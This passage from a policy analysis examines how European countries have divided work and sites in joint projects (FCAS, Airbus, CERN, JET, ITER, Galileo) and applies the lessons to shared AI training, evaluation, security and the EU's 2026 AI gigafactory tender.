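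They also disagreed over intellectual property. Dassault had designed the Rafale alone, and its chief executive, Éric Trappier, was reluctant to give Airbus sensitive data and patents, as Müller and Issel report in *Why the Franco-German FCAS fighter jet project failed*. Airbus had reason to want them, since a company does not learn to design an aircraft by building parts to another's drawings. The firms had also not agreed how to divide future revenues.

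Design studies began in 2020. In 2022, political leaders had to step in on workshare and access to each firm's existing technology before the programme could move to the next stage. It was due to enter a more advanced development phase in 2025, but neither company submitted the necessary bid, according to *FCAS*, an analysis by the British defence institute RUSI. Ministers failed to resolve the dispute that summer and autumn. They promised a joint statement by Christmas but did not produce one, and further attempts in March and April 2026 also failed.

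In early June, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, concluded that the companies could not agree. Officials confirmed on 8 June 2026 that the joint fighter had been scrapped (Tamsut, 2026, *Germany, France scrap joint fighter jet program*). The two governments said they would continue with the combat cloud, and planned talks in July on smaller joint projects. A network like this suits a looser partnership, because each country can connect its own aircraft to it once the countries agree on technical standards. RUSI doubted that the rest of the programme would continue so easily, and thought joint work on an engine was especially uncertain.

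The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, blamed the firms and said that both governments had wanted to continue. Merz had given a different explanation in February, when he said that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, and that Germany needed neither capability. He said the project could not go on if the two countries could not reconcile these requirements, according to TWZ's *Franco-German Future Fighter Effort Collapses Over Irreconcilable Differences*.

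The timing favours Pistorius's account. The partners already knew about France's nuclear and carrier requirements in 2017 and had worked around them for years. The programme stopped when the firms refused to bid. In early 2026, Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, proposed building two versions of the aircraft. If the requirements had been the only obstacle, this ought to have led to serious negotiation, but it made relations worse. But two versions would have lost much of the saving from a joint aircraft, so Dassault had more than one reason to dislike the idea.

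The differing requirements still made it harder to agree on who should lead the design. A carrier aircraft needs a stronger undercarriage and frame, and has to stay within the weight that the ship can handle. Whoever led the design would decide how much performance to give up for this. If the requirements had been identical, deferring to Dassault would have hurt mainly Airbus's own engineers and profits. Because they differed, it would also have meant lower performance for the German air force.

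Neither account explains why the governments gave way to the firms. RUSI points to changes in each side's alternatives. Germany now had a much larger defence budget, and Merz governed with a sister party from Bavaria, home to most of the country's military aircraft industry. Germany's tank industry was booming, so leading the joint tank project was no longer much compensation. Macron was politically weak and had little influence over Dassault, which had the skills to build a fighter alone, though the French treasury would struggle to pay for it. A country leaving a three-way project would pay about 1.7 times as much for development under the square-root rule. Both governments seem to have preferred that to forcing a compromise on their own industry.

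The firms' quarrel was thus the immediate cause of the project's failure. It ended the project because governments' alternatives had improved, which made them less willing to overrule the firms. The case also fits the prediction that members argue longest over what they cannot divide. The three countries agreed quite early to split the work into equal thirds, but spent years arguing over who would be in charge.

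### What changed at Airbus

Airbus is the best evidence that European countries can build aircraft together. French and German firms founded it in 1970 as a consortium, and Spanish and British firms joined later. Each partner owned part of the consortium and sold it sections of the aircraft. The partners kept control of their own factories and did not share their accounts, so Airbus managers knew what they paid for a wing but not what it had cost to make. A partner that argued for a cheaper supplier risked losing work at its own factory.

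The French, German and Spanish partners merged in 2000 to form EADS. In 2001 EADS and the British partner put their Airbus factories into a single company. Its managers could now see the costs and, in principle, move work between countries.

Airbus's sites did not immediately adopt the same way of working when they came under a single legal owner. In 2006, workers assembling the first A380s in Toulouse found that wiring bundles from Hamburg did not fit. Each aircraft contained about 500 kilometres of wire. Engineers in Hamburg had used an older version of the design software than those in Toulouse, and changes made at one site did not transfer correctly to the other. Production fell about two years behind schedule, and Airbus's parent company, EADS, expected to lose €4.8 billion in profit by 2010.

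The company then moved its sites to common design tools and replaced national divisions with units that each ran one part of the aircraft across several countries. In 2007 it also ended an arrangement under which EADS had a French and a German chief executive, each with a separate line of authority. Under a December 2012 agreement, the French and German governments gave up much of their power over the company, and each now owns about 10% of it.

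After these changes, Airbus did not repeat the wiring failure on its next large aircraft, the A350, though the plane was more than a year late. British workers still built the wings, German workers part of the fuselage and Spanish workers part of the tail, but the authority to change a design or overrule a site was no longer divided among countries.

Airbus had some advantages that a government project would lack. Airlines could buy from Boeing instead, so all the sites would lose work if an aircraft was badly built. The customers also wanted broadly the same aircraft, and none needed it to land on a ship. But the merger settled disputes only among the firms that had joined it. In FCAS, Airbus fought for German and Spanish shares of the work against a firm outside the merger.

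### From workshare to safety

Dividing a machine among more firms creates more interfaces, the points where one firm's part has to work with another's. If every partner's part connects with every other's, three partners have 3 connections, four have 6 and nine have 36. Europa and the A380 both ran into trouble at interfaces, even though each team could test its own part and find nothing wrong.

A project divided among member states needs one organisation to be responsible for the whole system. In aviation this is the design authority, which approves changes and answers for the safety of the complete aircraft. The Europa rocket project had no design authority with real power. When one stage failed, the central staff could not order another country's contractor to redesign its part, and each government could reasonably say that its own firm had met its specification.

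Workshare also makes faults harder to correct. A manager who loses confidence in a supplier would normally replace it, but the best replacement may be in a country that has already received its share. Under ESA's 1997 rules, industry bore the consequences if the distribution of work shifted during development, unless ESA's own changes had caused the shift. This gave companies good reason to deliver the shares they had promised. It also gave a lead company some reason to keep a weak foreign subcontractor, because it could bear the consequences of replacing one.

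The evidence of harm does not include fatal accidents, though. Europa never carried a crew, and no passenger has died in an A380 crash. Regulators would not have let airlines fly an A380 with unsafe wiring, so its faults led to delay and expense. Workshare is more dangerous when nobody outside the programme can hold back the product, or when managers try to make up lost time by cutting tests.

### What can be divided in AI development

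Some AI work is easy to divide. Each member can build applications for its own hospitals or tax offices, and a fault in one country's application will not necessarily spread to the others. Members can also collect data in their own languages, probably better than a central laboratory could.

Supplying training data needs more central control than building applications, because all the data goes into the same model. A biased or deliberately corrupted batch may have no visible effect until long after training, when it is difficult to trace the fault to a supplier. The laboratory that trains the model should therefore be able to reject a member state's data without having to give that state another contract in return.

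Evaluation is the task best suited to sharing. A second team testing the same model may find a danger that the first missed, whereas a second assembly line is usually a waste. A team from another country also has less reason to protect the developer. But a strict return rule, which gives each member work in proportion to its contribution, could assign tests to countries that lack the expertise. If a member is due €10 million of work and biological testing is the only contract left, it may get the contract without having the biologists. One body also has to review all the results together and decide whether to release the model, or nobody will be responsible for the gaps between tests.

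A large training run is much harder to split because the chips have to exchange their results constantly. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each site must send two bytes for every weight after each training step, and the link between sites carries 400 gigabits a second. Each exchange then takes 40 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds, training takes five times as long as it would at a single site. Engineers can let each site work alone for 100 steps before exchanging results, which cuts the added time to about 4%, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing.

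Distance is therefore a smaller obstacle than security. In this kind of training, every site holds a complete copy of the model's weights. If each site has an independent 2% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft across four sites is nearly 8%. The security of the least careful site may matter more than the average. A single security perimeter needs one authority to decide who may enter and what may leave, but workshare gives each member a claim to have its own firms inside.

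These limits leave little work to share out through contracts. Suppose a project spends 70% of its budget on one computing cluster, all of it with firms in the host country. The host contributes 30% of the budget. The other members contribute 70% but can compete for only the remaining 30% of the work. Even if they win all of it, their average return coefficient is 0.43, less than half the 0.9 in the ESA example. In practice, much of the cluster's budget would go to American chip companies, so the host might not do well either. Members that wanted a fair return would have to take most of it in another form, such as computing time or the right to use the model.

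## Choosing a site: CERN, JET, ITER and Galileo

When most of a project's budget goes to one facility, hosting it is the largest benefit the members have to allocate. European governments and their partners have competed over sites for a physics laboratory (CERN), two fusion experiments (JET and ITER) and a satellite navigation system (Galileo). In each case more than one site would have worked, so technical merit could not determine the choice.

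### CERN: five months

According to CERN, the provisional council planning the laboratory invited governments in May 1952 to offer a site by the end of July. Denmark proposed Copenhagen, France proposed Longjumeau near Paris, the Netherlands proposed Arnhem and Switzerland proposed Geneva. Kowarski (1961) recalled in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* that his staff used the same questionnaire to compare all four.

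The council met in Amsterdam in October. After a day of presentations, everyone agreed that all four sites were technically adequate, according to *CERN* (2024), a history by Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. Denmark withdrew first. Other delegates thought Copenhagen was remote and too much the domain of the physicist Niels Bohr, and the British worried that it was close to Russia. France withdrew because many countries wanted a smaller and less dominant host. Italy and France then backed Geneva, while Britain, Germany and the northern countries preferred Arnhem.

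The Netherlands gave way on Arnhem, and the council chose Geneva unanimously. Thirty years later, the Dutch delegate, Jan Hendrik Bannier, said that the French would have walked out if the dispute had continued, and that insisting on Arnhem might have endangered the whole project.

Denmark had withdrawn its bid on condition that Copenhagen became a centre for theory. The council kept all theoretical work there until Geneva had its essential buildings and equipment, which it expected to take three years. Neither Kowarski nor Nikhef mentions any compensation for the Netherlands, so the fear of losing France probably did more than compensation to settle the last round. The first budget was also small, at 120 million Swiss francs over seven years for all the members together.

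Voters in the canton of Geneva approved the laboratory in June 1953 by 16,539 votes to 7,332, according to CERN's *Where to build?*. Local communists had campaigned against it, and other opponents worried about safety and Swiss neutrality.

### JET: nearly two years

The Joint European Torus (JET) was an experiment to heat hydrogen gas inside a ring of magnets until its nuclei fused. A European team began designing it in 1973 at Culham, a British fusion laboratory near Oxford, and a committee assessed six possible sites. *The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983) gives the committee's ratings, which covered the handling of radioactive material because JET would eventually use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen.

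| Site | Power supply | Safe handling of radioactive material | Social conditions | Major fusion laboratory already there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadarache, France | good | excellent | very good | no |
| Culham, Britain | very good | fair | fair | yes |
| Garching, West Germany | good | fair | very good | yes |
| Ispra, Italy | excellent | very good | excellent | no |
| Jülich, West Germany | very good | very good | fair | yes |
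| Mol, Belgium | fair | very good | good | no |

The European Commission proposed Ispra in January 1976, and the ratings supported it, but Britain, France and West Germany were hostile. The committee of member states' ambassadors then favoured a site with existing fusion expertise, which counted against Ispra, and by March 1977 ministers had narrowed the choice to Culham and Garching. These were the only two sites rated no better than "fair" for handling radioactive material. The members required the host to bring its facilities up to an agreed minimum, so a low rating did not necessarily mean an unsafe machine. But fusion expertise, which two strong members, Britain and West Germany, could both offer, had displaced the handling of radioactive material, the criterion on which their sites scored worst.

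Ministers had first failed to agree on a site for JET in December 1975. A British minister told Parliament that some governments had insisted at the March 1977 meeting on settling the project's organisation before its site (Hansard, 1977). Heads of government failed to agree in June, as did foreign ministers in July and September. While JET was undecided, Britain also held up a larger fusion programme at Ispra, according to Hansard. One member of Parliament alleged that smaller countries had blocked Culham because Britain had rejected a deal on farm prices, but the government denied this.

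On 18 October 1977, German commandos, with British help, freed the passengers of a hijacked Lufthansa aircraft at Mogadishu. Research ministers chose Culham a week later. Edwards (2014), a fusion blogger, repeats the common story that the two governments had made an unofficial deal, but cites no document. Another explanation is that foreign ministers, also on 18 October, accepted the ambassadors' proposals on management and staff, which removed the obstacle that had stopped the March meeting. The rescue may have made it easier for Germany to concede, but ministers were already closer to a decision than they had been all year.

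Sheffield records no payment to Germany for giving way. The project's first head was a German, Hans-Otto Wüster, and his deputy was Paul-Henri Rebut, the French leader of the design team. These posts may have served as compensation, though Sheffield does not call them that. Britain had to pay to prepare the site and take responsibility for dismantling the machine. Otherwise hosting was cheap, since the host paid 10% of the project's cost, the Community 80% and the other participating organisations the remaining 10%.

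Sheffield concluded that the disagreement had nearly ended JET and advised later projects not to give members a veto. Construction went well, and the machine started on schedule in June 1983.

### ITER: eighteen months and half the bill

In December 2003 six members of ITER, a much larger fusion experiment, met near Washington to choose between Cadarache and Rokkasho, in northern Japan. China and Russia supported the European site, while the United States and South Korea supported the Japanese one, according to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005). Ministers declared both sites excellent and asked for more study. If one country had changed sides, there would have been a majority of four to two, but ITER (2025) says in its history of the dispute that the members wanted unanimity.

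In November 2004 the EU suggested that it could build the machine with China and Russia alone. By the following May, Europe and Japan had agreed on what a "Host" and a "non-Host" would each pay and receive, without naming which was which. In June the members chose Cadarache. The Ministerial Meeting for ITER's *The roles of the Host and the non-Host for the ITER Project* (2005) sets out the terms:

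- Europe would pay 50% of the construction cost, and the costs of preparing the site. Japan would pay 10%, as would each of the other four members.
- Japan would supply 20% of the components and 20% of the staff, twice its share of the cost. Europe transferred these extra shares from its own.
- Europe would support a suitable Japanese candidate for director-general, let Japan host many of the council's meetings, and accept voting weights that kept the host from dominating.
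- Europe and Japan would each put €339 million into joint fusion facilities in Japan.
- Europe would back Japan as host of the demonstration reactor planned to follow ITER, if countries built it together.

The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Site agreed on for the ITER international fusion device* (2005) puts the investment cost at €4.6 billion, so the transferred contracts were worth about €460 million. Without ESA's weighting, Japan's return coefficient was 2 and Europe's was 0.8. Japanese firms still had to make the components to earn the €460 million.

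It is hard to say which pressure mattered most, because Europe's threat, the compensation and a G8 summit in July 2005 all came within a few months. Yasuo Shimomura, who led the international ITER team, told Physics Today that Japan conceded because it wanted the project to go ahead and feared the effects of more delay. The order of the talks probably helped too, since a government that might end up in either role has reason to make both acceptable. However, Europe's threat had probably made Cadarache the likelier site before the terms were final.

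### Galileo: two centres and a promise

Galileo is the EU's counterpart to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. In December 2005 the companies then building it agreed to put one control centre at Oberpfaffenhofen, near Munich, and another at Fucino, east of Rome. Under the same agreement, the headquarters went to Toulouse and the operating company to London. DLR, the German space agency, promised 100 skilled jobs at the German centre and argued that having two centres would reduce the risk of malfunction (*Germany and Italy to operate Galileo control centres*, 2005).

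After the private consortium collapsed in 2007 and the EU took over the funding, the Spanish government demanded a third control centre, in Madrid. DW's *Galileo Contracts* (2007) reports that the plan had money for only two. On 29 November 2007, transport ministers outvoted Spain 26 to 1, which officials told SpaceNews was unprecedented.

Negotiators still kept talking to Spain because they wanted unanimous support. The next day Spain accepted a promise that its planned centre for safety services could become a full control centre by 2013, according to AFP's *EU rallies Spain to clinch unanimous Galileo deal* (2007). Spain settled for this possibility instead of a guarantee after the others had shown that they could go ahead without its support. Galileo was by then five years late, and national lobbying, cost overruns and quarrels between contractors had all contributed to the delay.

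### The outage of July 2019

Galileo's two centres normally backed each other up, but in July 2019 engineers were upgrading them in turn and the backup was unavailable. ESA's *Lessons Learned from the Galileo programme* (2024) describes three faults that coincided on 10 July. A device that helped to set Galileo's reference time malfunctioned, that device was not in its normal configuration, and someone mishandled temporary equipment. Any one or two of these faults alone would not have interrupted the service.

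Early on 11 July the system lost the ability to generate navigation messages. Switching to backup equipment did not work. By the time engineers understood the fault, they could no longer restart quickly, because the system had to recalculate the satellites' orbits and clock errors. Users had no navigation or timing service for six days.

The Commission appointed an independent board of inquiry, which blamed the mishandling and improper installation of equipment, according to de Selding's *Galileo July outage caused by 'mishandling & improper installation of equipment'*. The published findings do not attribute the outage to the division of ground control between Italy and Germany. The Commission kept the detailed analysis of causes to itself, as Spaceopal's *July Galileo Service Incident Inquiry Board Results* (2019) notes, so outsiders cannot rule out that the division contributed. But in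 April 2024 engineers carried out another large upgrade of the ground system without interrupting the service, while control was still split between centres in the two countries. This suggests that the 2019 outage resulted from how engineers managed that upgrade.

The board was much more critical of the split in responsibilities. The Commission, ESA and the GSA (the EU agency that provided the service) shared the management of Galileo. In *Governance of European Galileo programme on radar of an independent Inquiry Board*, Hansens reports from a board document that the chain of command was unclear and that there were "too many cooks in the kitchen". A source told Hansens that when something went wrong, the GSA called ESA, which asked the Commission for permission and then consulted its own engineers. The board wanted the GSA to have full authority over the service.

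Divided responsibility, which the board itself identified as a weakness, probably slowed the response. No published finding shows that it caused the failure or how many days it added. *The July Galileo Outage*, an independent analysis by Hubert, considers it likely that spreading work over so many agencies and companies made Galileo less reliable, but this is an inference from how the programme was organised.

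The effect on communication is clearer, because only the Commission could speak publicly about the outage, although the GSA and ESA knew more about it. One commentator quoted by Gutierrez, in *Brussels View*, complained that the first notice to users came 14 hours after the failure and gave no cause.

### When members compensate, split or stall

Countries naturally settle on a single host with side payments to the others when dividing a facility would ruin it or greatly raise its cost, as with CERN's accelerators and ITER's reactor. The losers also have to want the project more than they want to host it, and the winner needs something else to offer them. ITER had a great deal to offer because its thousands of components and its future facilities could go to different countries. CERN needed less because its members had committed little money and one of the strongest candidates had a famous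 institute that could use the theoretical work.

Members are more likely to split a site when its functions can be separated or duplicated cheaply. A control centre was a small part of Galileo, whose budget for 2007–2013 was €3.4 billion, so paying for a second one was better than a long quarrel between Germany and Italy. Technical reasons for a backup also made the split easier to defend. But the same reasoning could justify still more centres, as Spain's demand showed. The ministers kept the number at two only because they were ready to outvote a member.

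Long deadlocks occurred when two similarly strong candidates competed and any member could block the choice, as at JET and ITER. CERN's members also wanted agreement, but they faced an immediate danger that France would leave. JET's deadlines could be moved. The design team's contracts were due to expire in June 1977, but the Commission extended them so that ministers could keep negotiating.

The host's share of the cost probably matters too. If the host pays only a tenth, as at JET, winning is worth far more than losing, and each candidate has reason to wait for the other to give way. ITER's terms narrowed that gap by making the host pay half and doubling the non-host's share of the work. Europe and Japan agreed on the site less than two months after fixing those terms, though reaching them had taken well over a year.

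An AI project could copy this arrangement. Its host might pay a larger share of the costs and give up some of its computing time, while another member provides the director or receives a separate laboratory for testing models.

### Safety at one site and at several

A single site is easier to guard and oversee because thieves have fewer ways in, inspectors can see the whole operation, and one director can answer for it. Hoos and Irgens, who sit on the board of a confederation of European AI laboratories, count physical concentration among six reasons for CERN's success and argue that the EU's AI programmes have little in common with CERN. Their argument supports concentration for research more than for safety, and they do not compare CERN with similar dispersed laboratories.

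The drawback is that one country's police control the gates and one country's grid supplies the power. Voting weights can stop a host from dominating the council, as at ITER, but the site is still in the host's territory, and French nuclear regulators supervise the ITER reactor. The other members of a fusion project can accept this because a host that seized the machine would gain little without their components and staff. Seizing an AI cluster, however, could also give the host the model weights. The other members would need protection in place beforehand, such as holding part of the keys that unlock the model weights.

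With two sites, the effect depends on whether each can do the whole job. Suppose each site is out of action 1% of the time:

| Arrangement | Hours without service in a year |
|---|---|
| One site | 88 |
| Two sites, either of which can run everything, with unrelated faults | 1 |
| The same, but a tenth of each site's downtime comes from a fault that strikes both | 9 |
| Two sites with different jobs, both of them needed, with unrelated faults | 174 |

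A backup site can fail from the same fault as the main one. In November 2018 the clock in one of Galileo's timing facilities reset to a date in 1994. The same software error then caused the same fault at the backup facility, and the service was down for a few hours. A second site protects against fire or a local power cut, but much less against a defect that both sites share.

Full duplicates also change who controls the project. If either site can run everything, neither host can cripple or halt the project by closing its own site. For an AI model, each host would have a complete set of weights that it could run alone. If the sites do different jobs, each host can stop the system by withdrawing its part, but interruptions are more frequent. These are a serious problem for a navigation service that ships and aircraft use. A design that requires both hosts to take part would be more practical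 for an AI project, because developers can usually pause a training run for a day and resume it from a saved copy.

A deadlock avoids all of these risks while nothing is built, but members may meanwhile build their own systems without joint oversight. A project that starts late is also under pressure to save time on testing. ESA found that schedule pressure led engineers to overlook a fault in Galileo's solar panels that was visible in the test reports. One of the two panels on each of the first two satellites in that series failed to open. Quarrels over sites were only one of many causes of the delays behind that pressure.

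## Where AI compute is being placed in Europe and the United States

CERN, JET and ITER each needed a single site, so only one candidate could win. AI computing can be spread across several places, which makes it easier to avoid choosing between candidates. The European Union already supports 19 smaller facilities in 16 countries and now plans up to seven large ones. In the United States, companies choose the sites. States compete for the facilities, but towns and counties can reject them.

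### From supercomputers to gigafactories

EuroHPC began in 2018 so that European governments could buy supercomputers together, with national money matching the EU's. It has since installed 12 machines, including JUPITER in Germany. In December 2024 it chose the first seven AI factories, according to EUbusiness' *EU selects 7 consortia to set up AI factories* (2024). An AI factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with free help for start-ups and small firms. By June 2026 there were 19, at a total cost of €2.6 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026). Thirteen "antennas" offer similar help without a large machine of their own.

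An AI factory therefore costs about €137 million on average, which most governments that want one can afford. A gigafactory costs roughly 30 times as much. Early plans were for up to five gigafactories, and the EU's InvestAI programme was to raise €20 billion for them, according to dig.watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU raised the number to seven after the strong response to its 2025 call. The investment it hoped for also rose, to €30 billion. This expansion fits the theory of joint decisions, which predicts that members will add places and money when they cannot easily refuse one another.

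Eighteen EU countries signed the agreement to buy computing time together. Each government joined either the competition for medium facilities or the one for large facilities. The table combines the lists in Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* with the minimum sizes in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026).

| | Medium facilities | Large facilities |
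|---|---|---|
| Winners | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |
| Contributing countries | Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Sweden | none |
| Chips at opening, in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

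JUPITER, the most powerful existing AI factory, has about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A medium gigafactory would open at about the same size and then triple.

Ten countries are competing for seven places if the contributing countries expect at most a smaller site. France and Germany are in different competitions, so neither can take the other's place, which avoids the kind of contest between two strong candidates that delayed JET and ITER.

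### How the public money works

Regulation 2026/150, in force since January 2026, lets the EU support a gigafactory in either of two ways. It can pay part of the cost of the computers, or it can promise to buy computing time. The tender uses only the promise to buy, which works as follows:

1. Before the tender opens, a government that wants a gigafactory commits itself to pay its share of one on its own territory.
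2. Companies form a consortium and bid. Independent experts rank the bids, and EuroHPC's governing board makes the awards.
3. The EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, within a fixed ceiling for each facility.
4. The host country at least matches the EU's purchase, alone or with other countries.
5. The consortium raises the money, builds the facility within 18 months of signing and passes a technical audit. Public payments then begin and run for five years.

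If a country wins nothing, its government owes nothing under its commitment, though it may still buy computing time elsewhere. EuroHPC JU told governments in a note that they would have no part in evaluating or selecting bids. This slightly understates their role, since participating countries sit on the governing board that approves the result. Still, ministers cannot openly trade one site for another as they did over JET.

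If a facility's computing equipment costs €3 billion, 17 per cent of that is €510 million. The equipment includes chips, storage, networks, cooling and software, but not the building or the running costs. The amount the EU would actually spend depends on the competition the facility enters.

| Millions of euros | Medium facility | Large facility |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of equipment cost | 510 | 510 |
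| EU ceiling, including expansion | 500 | 1,000 |
| Most the EU could spend | 500 | 510 |
| EU money committed now | 100 | 200 |
| EU money committed now, plus the host's match | 200 | 400 |

The consortium that builds the large facility could receive up to €1,020 million from the EU and the host together, about a third of the equipment cost. Only €400 million of that is firmly committed, which is 13% of the equipment cost, or 9% of the whole project if it costs €4.5 billion. The consortium has to provide computing time in return for all of this funding.

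The EU has committed €1 billion to the seven facilities, with €100 million for each of the four medium ones and €200 million for each of the three large ones. A further €4 billion would pay for the expansions, but it depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments have yet to agree. Matching national money would bring the public total to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add at least €20 billion.

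The fixed ceilings limit the tendency to overbuild when others share the cost. A host that wants a larger site has to find companies willing to pay for it. The rules also restrain bidding wars between governments. If national pledges for a facility exceed the EU's contribution, the governments normally reduce them to match it. A government that wants to buy more computing time has to comply with the EU's limits on state aid.

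### Deadlines and bids

The tender opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. On 22 October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids by that date is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

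In a second postponement, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium facilities to 4 February 2027 so that all governments could finish their budgets and commit funds, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Bids for large facilities remained due on 3 December. Under the rules EuroHPC presented in June, national commitments become binding six weeks before bids close. If that still holds, the thirteen governments supporting medium facilities have until 24 December. The delay so far comes from the time governments need to find money, and there is no sign of a dispute over sites.

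Several bids are public. In Portugal, a state development bank is steering a bid for Sines, a port south of Lisbon with undersea cables and ample power. The government would buy up to €200 million of computing time, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). Novinky.cz's *Čekání na AI gigafactory se protáhne. Brusel posunul termín* (2026) reports that the telecoms company České Radiokomunikace plans a Czech bid. A consortium called ÆTHER announced its bid in July and promised to use European chips from Axelera and SiPearl, according to ServerNews' *Европейские ИИ-гигафабрики ÆTHER получат суверенные чипы Axelera и SiPearl* (2026). The French government has pledged €100 million for a facility in France and is looking for partners abroad.

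Deutsche Telekom has been more cautious. According to Bernhard in *Ausverkauft*, its chief executive, Tim Höttges, set conditions for bidding because he thought the tender promised too little use of the capacity. Yet the company is spending almost €250 million to double the number of chips at its Munich AI data centre. Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that the first part of the centre is fully booked, with Siemens and Daimler Trucks among its customers. After the expansion, the centre will use 20 MW, less than a seventh of what a large gigafactory needs. Telekom evidently sees enough demand for the smaller centre but wants more assurance before it builds a gigafactory.

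The most dispersed bid comes from Nokia, Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage manufacturer Skeleton. They would link sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia and Valmiera in Latvia with a fourth in Sweden, where they have not yet chosen a location (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). All four countries support medium facilities, so the February deadline should apply.

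The four sites would count as one project and share one EU contribution. At least one must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents. If only one does, the EU divides its purchases in proportion to the number of chips at each site. In an example from the tender, a site with 40,000 chips and another with 10,000 would receive €160 million and €40 million. If sites in two countries both reach that size, they receive equal amounts, even if one has twice as many chips as the other. West Germany's Länder often settled on equal shares too, because members then didn't have to argue over who deserved more.

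### Foreign anchor customers

Public purchases leave at least two-thirds of the equipment cost for other customers to cover. Investors want some of those customers to sign long contracts before construction starts. A customer whose contract makes a project financeable is called an anchor customer. Bidders must show that they have found demand, but that demand need not come from Europe.

American cloud companies are obvious candidates to buy gigafactory capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for European data centres by 2028, according to a Commission forecast cited by Open Future. If public authorities bought a third of a gigafactory's capacity and these three companies took 65% of the rest, the companies would have about 43% of the total. This is only an illustration, since the winning consortia may find other customers, but it shows how a publicly supported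 European facility could end up providing more capacity to American companies than to public authorities.

A foreign anchor customer may run part of the computers itself and sell services from that part. The tender exempts those services from the general rules that keep data and operations under European control. The company that coordinates the project must still be under European control, and the operator must screen all users, including the anchor customer's.

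Open Future argues that the programme may rely on the same companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. The industry association EAIF (2026) had asked EuroHPC in March to assess whether including large foreign cloud companies in a consortium would create dependence. Their presence does have a practical advantage, because a facility without a large customer might never open or might stand half empty. The tender treats the arrangement as temporary and asks bidders for a timetable for bringing in more European users. But an anchor customer's contract could last for years, and a consortium that depends on that customer for 40% of its income will find it hard to enforce the timetable.

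The gigafactories will also depend on American chips, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. Spreading the buildings across Europe does not reduce this dependence.

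### Does politics or engineering explain the spread?

Using more than one site makes engineering sense. After expansion, seven facilities of the minimum size would together need 930 MW for computing, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and few places in Europe could connect that much new demand quickly. Ireland, where data centres already use more than a fifth of the electricity, is one of the countries that will contribute without leading a bid. Having several sites also protects users against a local power cut.

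Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, can be spread over many places, but most uses do not require a site in each country because distance adds little delay. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a signal between Lisbon and Helsinki, some 3,400 km apart, makes the round trip in about 34 milliseconds, while a chatbot often takes seconds to finish an answer. Factory robots and other machines that must react at once are exceptions.

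There is no engineering reason to split the EU's planned computing across seven sites. Meta is planning a single campus in Louisiana with more than two gigawatts of power, more than twice the minimum that the EU's seven facilities would need together. Europe's grids may not support a campus that large, but a few 300 MW sites would still concentrate computing much more than the present plan does.

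The tender's rules on borders are a better test. Suppose a consortium builds a large site in Germany and a small one 200 km away, linked by fast fibre. If the small site is also in Germany, the EU buys time only from the large one. If it is in another participating country, the EU can buy time from both. The distance and equipment are the same, so only politics can explain the difference. The small foreign site must perform a useful function, such as backup, but a small site in Germany could do that too.

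Other rules have the same effect. A consortium spread over several countries can include only one site in each. It can also score highly for impact by strengthening more national or regional "ecosystems" and contributing to a "balanced pan-European AI landscape".

The matching rule probably matters most. Each government's pledge applies only to its own territory. France's €100 million is exactly enough to match the EU's initial purchase from one medium facility, and Portugal's €200 million exactly enough for one large facility. If the two best bids in a competition came from the same country, its government would have to find more money before both could win. Nine EU members, including the Netherlands and Austria, did not sign the joint agreement in July. A site in any of those nine countries would lack the national commitment that the regulation requires, however good its power supply.

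There are thus engineering reasons to have several sites, but the reasons for putting them in different countries are largely political. Within a country, bidders seem freer to choose sites for their power and cable connections, as at Sines.

Spreading the EU's money across more facilities reduces the share it can buy from each. The €1 billion that the EU has committed could buy the full 17% from a single facility with €5.9 billion of computing equipment. Split among seven facilities with €3 billion of equipment each, it would cover less than 5%. Each consortium would then have to rely more on private customers, at least until the next EU budget. But governments might not have agreed to pay for one facility in another country, so the alternative to seven facilities may have been none, or whatever each country would have built alone.

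### Training runs and security

Seven facilities of the minimum size would have a total of 600,000 H100-equivalents after expansion. A training run confined to one large site could use a sixth of that. A run that needed all the chips for 30 days would take 180 days at that site, if nobody else used it. Developers can train one model across distant sites, but the delays described earlier make this less efficient, and the seven consortia would have to agree on a schedule.

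Public researchers will have even less computing for a single run, because they are buying only part of each facility's time. Under the tender, operators would provide a large undivided block for exceptional work, such as training a foundation model, only on a "best-efforts" basis. A commercial customer with a firm contract could therefore get priority.

Spreading the chips across sites is less of an obstacle to running models, adapting existing ones or training specialised ones. If most European demand is for this kind of work, several medium sites could be more useful than one enormous one. The plan is less suited to matching the leading American developers, because it divides the computing power between sites.

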